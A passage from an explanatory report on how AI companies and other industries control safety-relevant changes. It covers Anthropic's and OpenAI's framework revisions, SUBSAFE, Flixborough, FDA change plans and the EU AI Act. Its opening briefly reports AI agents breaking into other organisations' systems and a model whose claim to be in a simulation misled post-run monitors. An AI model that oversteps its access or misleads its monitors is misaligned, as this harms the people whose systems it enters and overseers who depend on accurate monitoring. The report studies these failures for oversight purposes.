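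*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as a risk in itself. Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They also identified ways a model could weaken the company's defences, including "organisational drift caused by over-reliance on AI". On this view, even a model with no hidden aims could leave weaknesses that a later model exploits.

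One way this could happen is through people's process models. Engineers who read transcripts learn how their AI models behave and where their tools fail. If they read only an AI's summaries, their understanding of the systems they run may gradually worsen, which would make errors in the summaries harder to notice.

The incidents show that such errors can happen. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. When the company tested new monitors on the old incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, they treated its claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor is not an independent safeguard if it makes the same error as the model it monitors.

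But these are examples of AI tools making mistakes, not of people losing their understanding. The reviewers brainstormed their scenario, and testing it would require a record of how well staff understood their systems before and after handing over the work. People also made some of the errors in 2026. OpenAI's responders let the June test continue, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings that were correct.

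Companies can't go back to having people read every transcript when there are hundreds of millions of them. They can have people check samples that an AI did not select, and let outsiders look at the same records. Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

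## How AI companies have rewritten their safety commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules for handling dangerous models well before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Such documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, work in roughly the same way. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. It tests new models for that ability and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. Companies call the point at which the promise takes effect a capability threshold.

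AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. An engineer can check a change to a chemical tank's fill limit by recalculating the safe level. AI companies have no accepted calculation of this kind, so it is much harder to tell whether a new version of a framework corrects a mistake or removes a requirement that had become inconvenient.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

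Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

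Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept this commitment but relaxed several of the rules around it. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had broken some of these rules in small ways. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they might have underestimated its abilities. In one field, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

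The new version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic disclosed the lapses and gave a plausible explanation for the changes, though changing a rule after breaking it looks suspicious. It said that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict the margin reliably. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, and introduced reports on models' abilities and safeguards.

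Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

In May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects models from theft, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers ASL-3 addresses mostly do not depend on theft. That may be right, but the change came eight days before Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had changed its mind about the threat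 or had found the old standard too hard to meet in time.

### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

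Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic must delay until it can do the same. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

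Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety commitments was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A pause by one company can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much it changes what rivals do. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful company has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and two careless rivals have a 2 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.4 per cent. If the careful company pauses and the rivals' risks stay the same, the chance falls to about 4.0 per cent. But if its customers and researchers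 move to the rivals, and this raises each rival's risk to 2.3 per cent, the chance rises to about 4.5 per cent. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of how much a pause would change what rivals do.

Anthropic also thought that earlier versions had tried to be too precise. It could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, and it had found lists of required controls "overly rigid". Version 3.0 instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. This standard is easier to adapt to new models, but also easier to satisfy with a poor argument. Anthropic notes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

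Version 3.0 also added some requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report on a highly capable model if the public version omits important information.

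The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside researchers it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. That suggests the company takes the goals seriously, although it chose the goal and judged the result itself.

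### Thresholds that kept changing

Anthropic issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between April and July 2026. In April, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also added that it might pause in situations the policy did not cover. The July version requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public report. Some of the other changes are harder to classify.

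| Subject | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that plausibly owes much to automation |
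| New chemical and biological weapons | Models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced expert teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Models that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |
| Who may read the full Risk Reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

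The weapons threshold now covers less destructive weapons, but it requires the model to replace a rare expert instead of just helping a team. Anthropic restricted access to the full reports because some of their contents were highly sensitive and the company was growing. The restriction is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people who could object to a weak argument.

Anthropic's July change seemed to make the AI research threshold harder to reach. The threshold would no longer be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

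Four months later, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it. However, crossing it no longer requires the company to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering another revision, this time to preserve human control over the development of its models.

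### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises it as limiting the development or deployment of models according to their level of risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under this version, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous abilities if it thought the safeguards reduced the risk to medium or lower.

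OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what counts as reducing a risk sufficiently and set two capability thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The new framework no longer covered persuasion. Instead, OpenAI would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

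The most disputed change concerned competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk does not increase. Fortune writes that this means OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

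The condition about overall risk may not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose one careless company releases a dangerous model, and a second relaxes its safeguards because the public already faces most of the danger. A third company with the same clause can point to both. Each can argue that it adds very little to the existing risk, but the total grows with every release. NASA's baseline for acceptable damage to the shuttle shifted in a similar way.

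OpenAI's revision in August 2026 went the other way. It followed the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document largely dating from 2023.

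OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models under the stricter approach required about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the announcement, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced training runs could continue, and described a framework for this as still in progress.

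By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It had also introduced safety cases and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These requirements cover the period before release, which is when the agents had escaped. But the company still mostly judges its own work, because an internal advisory group reviews the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees that group.

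### What a conditional promise is worth

A safety commitment matters most when a company would prefer to do something else. The obvious objection to Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's clause about competitors is that a commitment doesn't constrain a company if the company can relax it when it becomes burdensome.

That is somewhat overstated, because both companies have slowed down since weakening their promises. OpenAI said that its pause in training and testing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. But both slowdowns were voluntary, and the companies could choose differently next time. A firm commitment lets employees, rivals and governments know in advance what a company will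 do.

Anthropic could reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would later break, since governments might rely on the absolute promise and delay making laws. This is a good reason to be open about the change, but it also supports the critics' view that a voluntary pledge was never a dependable safeguard in a close race.

### Four tests for a revision

Companies need to be able to correct bad rules, so the fact that a requirement became weaker is not enough to show that the revision was unjustified. Four questions can help to tell a justified revision from erosion:

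1. Did the company make the change before its models came near the threshold?
2. Did it give new evidence that the old requirement was wrong or unnecessary?
3. Did it replace the old safeguard with another that protects against the same danger?
4. Did anyone outside the company approve the change?

A company close to a threshold has more to gain from moving it. NASA waived the shuttle's requirement for a backup seal only days before a launch. Late changes should therefore need better evidence than early ones, but they can be justified, because a company may learn that a threshold is badly defined only when a model comes close to it. A late change that tightens the rules, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, is less suspicious because the company gives up some of its freedom.

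The timing of Anthropic's version 3.0 counts against it, because the company was close to the point at which the old policy would have demanded more. Two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and show how it had reduced them, though it would not by itself have forced a pause.

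The evidence for the change was mixed. Anthropic had learned over more than two years that detailed thresholds and lists of controls were hard to get right. But its argument about competitors was not new, since it already had competitors in 2023, and it gave no example of a pause that had made the world less safe. Risk Reports and outside reviews partly replace the old pledge by making a bad decision more visible, but they don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead with one. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

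On these tests, Anthropic had a fairly good case for changing how it defines thresholds and safeguards, but a much weaker one for dropping the pause pledge. The difficulty of writing precise rules doesn't justify letting a company continue when it knows its safeguards are inadequate. Only the argument about competitors could justify that, and Anthropic supported it with reasoning rather than evidence. Dropping the pledge looks more like erosion than justified revision, even though other parts of the policy became stricter.

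OpenAI's April 2025 clause about competitors is better timed, at least for the most dangerous models, because OpenAI did not designate a model as Critical until more than 16 months later. It also leaves the normal safeguards in place until a rival acts. But OpenAI wrote the clause in anticipation of a future release, not in response to new evidence, so it resembles an advance waiver. OpenAI's management makes the final decisions about safeguards, on the advice of an internal group, and The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A fair judgement of the clause would depend on how OpenAI used it, particularly on whether it published its evidence that the overall risk had not increased.

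### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one or an outsider to approve the change, so a developer can still weaken its safeguards.

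SB 53's duty to justify changes may also not cover some of the companies' broader promises. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own section on updating the document and approving changes. If the duty covers only these legal documents, SB 53 would not require a company to explain why it dropped a voluntary promise.

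New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers of advanced models, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits, which could catch a company that ignores its own framework. Audits would be less useful against a company that rewrites the framework first, because an auditor checking compliance would compare the company's conduct with the new text. To catch erosion, the auditor would also have to compare the new text with the old one and ask why it had changed.

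Both companies now argue for rules that would also apply to their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development, including how far AI systems may improve themselves. If every company had to follow the same limit, Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its pause pledge would be weaker, because a careful company would no longer be slowing down alone.

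A few hours after Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI published its own. It wants companies to meet shared standards and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. It suggests measuring capability by combining perplexity (how well a model predicts text) with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

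## Controlling planned changes: submarines, chemical plants, medical software and the EU AI Act

AI companies mostly judge their own changes. Since 1963, the US Navy has tried not to let the people who build and repair its submarines judge theirs. Leveson devotes a chapter to the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, because she thinks it disproves the idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems.

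### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, describes the Navy's best guess about the cause. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

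The Navy had evidence that many of the joints were bad. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but *Thresher* went back to sea. Leveson adds that investigators found that records for some of the work on the submarine were incomplete or missing.

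### How SUBSAFE controls changes

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months. Its only purposes are to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy applies SUBSAFE's strict rules only to the parts that matter for flooding and recovery, such as the hull and the seawater valves. Leveson thinks this focus makes the extra work easier for people to accept.

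All work inside the boundary must produce records that someone else can verify, such as test results and a signed form for each weld. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. If one is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, even if the welder did the job well. It also doesn't accept estimates of the probability of failure, because they usually can't be verified.

The Navy divides authority among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The technical authority sets the standards and rules on exceptions. A safety office audits everyone's compliance. Any of the three can stop a certification until the problem is resolved.

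Shortly before the loss of Columbia, NASA (2002) compared these arrangements with its own. NASA's project managers could negotiate their technical requirements, while the Navy's could not. The Navy rarely grants exceptions for a new submarine. If a submarine is already in service, the Navy may accept a departure from the specification after technical analysis, sometimes with a limit, such as a maximum depth until the submarine returns to port for repairs.

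A submarine's certification can lapse. Whenever workers might alter something inside the boundary, they follow a procedure called re-entry control. They write down the job and the standard it must meet, sign for the work and the tests, and have someone independent check the paperwork before closing the job. Crews and shipyards also inspect regularly for wear and age, and the Navy can forbid a submarine to dive if they miss an inspection. The safety office at headquarters must do an audit when a submarine stays in the shipyard for more than six months. For shorter stays, the shipyard and the fleet audit the work, and headquarters periodically checks that the shipyard's process is sound.

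A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, and about 80 per cent of them come from other organisations that do SUBSAFE work. They look for violations of written requirements and try not to blame individuals. Auditors also examine headquarters every two years. Once a year, staff watch a film about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The rules have changed too. The Navy amended the original criteria 37 times in 11 years before turning them into a manual in 1974. A committee of admirals, senior civilians and programme managers approves or rejects proposed policy changes, so a manager who finds a rule inconvenient can't rewrite it alone.

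### How much the record proves

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Luck is a poor explanation for this drop. If losses had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of losing no more than one submarine in 40 years would have been about 1 in 40,000.

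But using the old average overstates the evidence for SUBSAFE. Leveson lists only three losses after 1944: *Cochino* in 1949, *Stickleback* in 1958 and *Thresher*. At that rate, the chance of losing no more than one submarine in 40 years would be about 1 per cent. The Navy created SUBSAFE because of the loss of *Thresher*, so counting it makes the earlier period look unusually bad. Without it, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. *Cochino* sank after a battery explosion and *Stickleback* after a collision, so only *Thresher* closely resembled the accident that SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. The Navy was also replacing its diesel submarines with nuclear ones, and nobody can separate the effect of that change from that of the programme.

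An accident in 2005 is more informative than the count. USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain head-on, killing one crew member and badly damaging the bow. The pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. This was a very severe test of the parts that SUBSAFE protects, but one collision can't show that an uncertified submarine would have sunk.

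The loss of *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, complicates the record. The Navy had planned to make the new safety improvements during a 1967 overhaul but cut the work back to return the submarine to sea sooner, according to EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)*. Leveson writes that the head of the Navy allowed the reduced overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections under Cold War pressure.

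Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed, and Leveson thinks one of the submarine's own torpedoes most likely exploded. However, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* describes the cause as a mystery. If that is right, nobody can rule out that certification would have made a difference. Leaving *Scorpion* out because it was uncertified also hides the fact that, less than four years after issuing the requirements, the Navy postponed them for a submarine it wanted back at sea.

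The programme itself also eroded. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984, after two decades without losing a certified submarine. Sullivan reports that reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people were beginning to treat standards as goals. Until 1986, auditors examined individual submarines but not the organisations that worked on them. The Navy then extended the audits to every level, including headquarters. It noticed the erosion and responded before a certified submarine sank, which is better evidence for SUBSAFE than the years without a loss. In a later lecture reported by NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, Sullivan described complacency as part of a cycle that leads to the next tragedy.

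A fraud at a foundry near Seattle went unnoticed for much longer. The head of metallurgy falsified strength tests over 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines. Contractors used the castings to make submarine hulls, which are inside the SUBSAFE boundary. A laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017. A system that relies on signed records can reject work that has no record, but it can easily accept a false record. To detect the fraud, auditors would have had to retest some of the steel.

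### What SUBSAFE depends on

Leveson believes that most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry, and notes that contractors already employ much of its workforce of 40,000. But those contractors have a single customer that can refuse to accept a submarine, an arrangement NASA summed up as "no certification, no submarine". A company selling software to thousands of customers has no buyer with that power, and customers who don't want to wait for an audit can go to a competitor.

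The Navy's hazard is also easy to define. Engineers know what a watertight hull is and can test one under pressure, but they have no comparable test for whether a language model will refuse every dangerous request. Submarines change slowly, too. Each takes about five years to build, and the Navy bases each new class on its predecessors, so a rule written for one class usually makes sense for the next.

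Many of the people who design and repair submarines also go to sea in them for trials, so they have a personal reason to care whether the welds are sound. NASA judged the programme relatively immune to budget pressure because the Navy can't have the submarine without the certificate. Staff cuts still affected it. The Navy had delegated some decisions about defects to shipyards and other organisations, partly because it was shrinking its headquarters. In 2003, Sullivan said he was worried about having enough engineers to check the work.

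### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

Most companies that change dangerous equipment don't answer to a separate technical authority. The chemical industry learned the danger of this at Flixborough, in eastern England. The Nypro works there heated cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure in a row of six reactors. In March 1974, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

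Each reactor stood slightly lower than the one before, so the pipe needed two bends. Flexible bellows connected each end to a reactor. Because the ends were at different heights, the pressure inside pushed on them along two different lines and tended to twist the pipe. Nobody calculated this force. The staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, supported it on scaffolding and tested it for leaks, but they did not test it at the pressure that would open the plant's safety valves. The works' senior mechanical engineer had left, and Nypro had not yet replaced him.

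On 1 June, the pipe gave way and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe failed because nobody had designed it properly, although some engineers have since argued that another failure came first. Either way, the people who installed the pipe treated the job as plumbing, even though a failure of the pipe could kill everyone nearby, and no rule required them to consider what the change might do.

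### Management of change in chemical plants

Engineers now call the remedy "management of change". In the United States it became law with OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the federal workplace-safety regulator. Its section on changes, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), applies to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and any change to a facility that affects a covered process. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), an Energy Department handbook, reproduces much of the wording, and the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of change*, sets out the same steps. Before making a change, the employer's written procedures must deal with:

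1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its effect on safety and health;
3. any changes to the operating procedures;
4. how long the change will last;
5. who has to authorise it.

The employer must then train the people affected before the changed process starts up, and update the plant's safety information and operating procedures where necessary.

At Flixborough, the first two steps would have required someone to explain why the pipe was strong enough, and the fourth would have set a date for removing it. But filling in a form doesn't guarantee a good analysis. Boeing reviewed the stronger version of MCAS and still kept a wrong assumption about pilots.

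The employer decides whether a change needs a review and who approves it. The regulator can inspect the procedures afterwards but does not approve each change. The rule does not require the approver to be independent of the plant's production managers, so a small plant could comply by having the manager who wants the change approve it. The Navy's division of authority is meant to prevent this.

A very broad exemption lets employers skip the review for a "replacement in kind", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.119* (2009) defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without it, a plant would have to hold a safety review for every new gasket. But SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, an article for practitioners, notes that the regulators never defined "change", and questions the industry's habit of treating two valves as equivalent because their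 materials and pressure ratings match. A specification covers only the properties its writer thought to include. A new valve that closes at once, where the old one closed slowly, may meet the specification and still send a damaging pressure wave through the pipe.

### Medical software that changes under a plan

Reviewing every change becomes harder when a product is supposed to keep improving. In the United States, a company usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its purpose. A company that retrains its AI software several times a year might need a review each time, or put off useful improvements to avoid the paperwork.

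In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The protocol must specify which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as passing, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.

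In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described hypothetical intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new patient data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original software catches 95 per cent of emergencies and gives ten false alarms a day. The manufacturer could release an update that catches 95 per cent with six false alarms a day, but not one that catches 93 per cent with three, even if nurses preferred it.

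Now suppose the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. In the FDA's example, adding this prediction is outside the plan because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm. They might start treatment for an emergency that never comes. The manufacturer would have to apply again, even if the predictions were accurate.

The FDA decides in advance which changes are acceptable, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update falls within the plan and has passed its tests. This is more demanding than the chemical rule, under which no regulator sees the criteria beforehand. It is also harder for the manufacturer to excuse a bad result, because it wrote down the pass mark before testing. NASA's managers, by contrast, kept adjusting the acceptable amount of damage to the shuttle after seeing new damage.

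Evidence that change control plans keep patients safe is harder to find than evidence that companies can get them approved. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of such a plan. These approvals show that a regulator and a company can agree on limits for future changes. To find out whether those limits keep patients safe, researchers would need to know how many updates companies made under their plans, how many failed their tests, and how the updated devices performed in hospitals that had not supplied any of the data.

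### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to a much wider range of products. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education and the safety of some products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

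Monthly retraining of a program that ranks job applicants is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and described its effects in the original assessment. If the provider later adds an analysis of applicants' voices that makes the rankings less accurate for people with a strong accent, that is probably a substantial modification. Using the program to decide which current employees to dismiss would change its purpose and also require a new assessment.

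Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves, so the company that wants to make a change also decides whether the change is substantial. National authorities can challenge that decision, but only if they learn about the change. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside certification, may need to be assessed by an independent body. Unlike the FDA, the Act doesn't require other providers to get a regulator's approval for their plans for future changes.

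The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring a system after they sell it, with a plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most serious cases. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too and pass information back to the provider. This monitoring could reveal problems that arise without any modification, such as a hiring program that becomes less accurate because the kinds of people applying have changed.

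These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how providers interpret "substantial". The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

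The delay also affects older systems, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it gives the owner of an old system a reason to avoid improving it, or to describe an improvement as minor.

### Changes that can escape review

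Each of these rules is a test of whether a single change matters, so a series of small changes can pass even if together they matter. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of tumours, and each update may detect up to one percentage point fewer than the version it replaces. After ten updates the program might detect only 80 per cent, although every update passed. Comparing each update with the original version would stop this at the second update. The 2022 US law contains a safeguard of this type. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes made under a plan.

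The OSHA rule for chemical plants also requires employers to update and revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years, which gives them a chance to notice the combined effect of many small changes. Under the EU AI Act, a provider could argue that each of ten updates leaves its system compliant. Monitoring data might show a decline, but only if the provider kept comparing the results with those in the original assessment.

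People can also change how they use or run a system without modifying it. A hospital might move the intensive care software to an ordinary ward, where patients walk about and disturb the sensors. The manufacturer has modified nothing, so its change control plan does not apply. In a chemical plant, a budget cut might leave one operator doing the work of two. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when such organisational changes need a review. Mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions can all require one if they affect the process, its equipment or its procedures. The lawyer who wrote the article suspects that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the memorandum. Such a review should examine changes like the cuts to maintenance and staffing at Bhopal.

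The EU Act deals with new uses more directly. An employer who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. This closes a gap in the law, but a personnel manager who starts pasting applications into a chatbot may not realise that doing so can change the employer's legal duties, and the chatbot's developer may never find out.

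Changes by a supplier are even harder to control, because the company responsible for the product may not know about them. A firm that builds hiring software on another company's language model could find that the model behaves differently after an update, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. The Act requires suppliers of AI models and components to agree in writing to give providers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on them. Neither duty gives the hiring firm a right to keep using the old version, but the firm can negotiate for that right and repeat its own tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

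A company may also modify the supplier's model itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the company takes on the duties of a model developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this. The threshold spares small companies from duties meant for the largest developers, but computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusals. If the fine-tuned model becomes part of a high-risk system, the provider still has to consider whether it has made a substantial modification. If the model doesn't become part of such a system, the Act may not require anyone to test the refusals again.

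## Detecting unplanned changes: tested assumptions, warning indicators and updated safety cases

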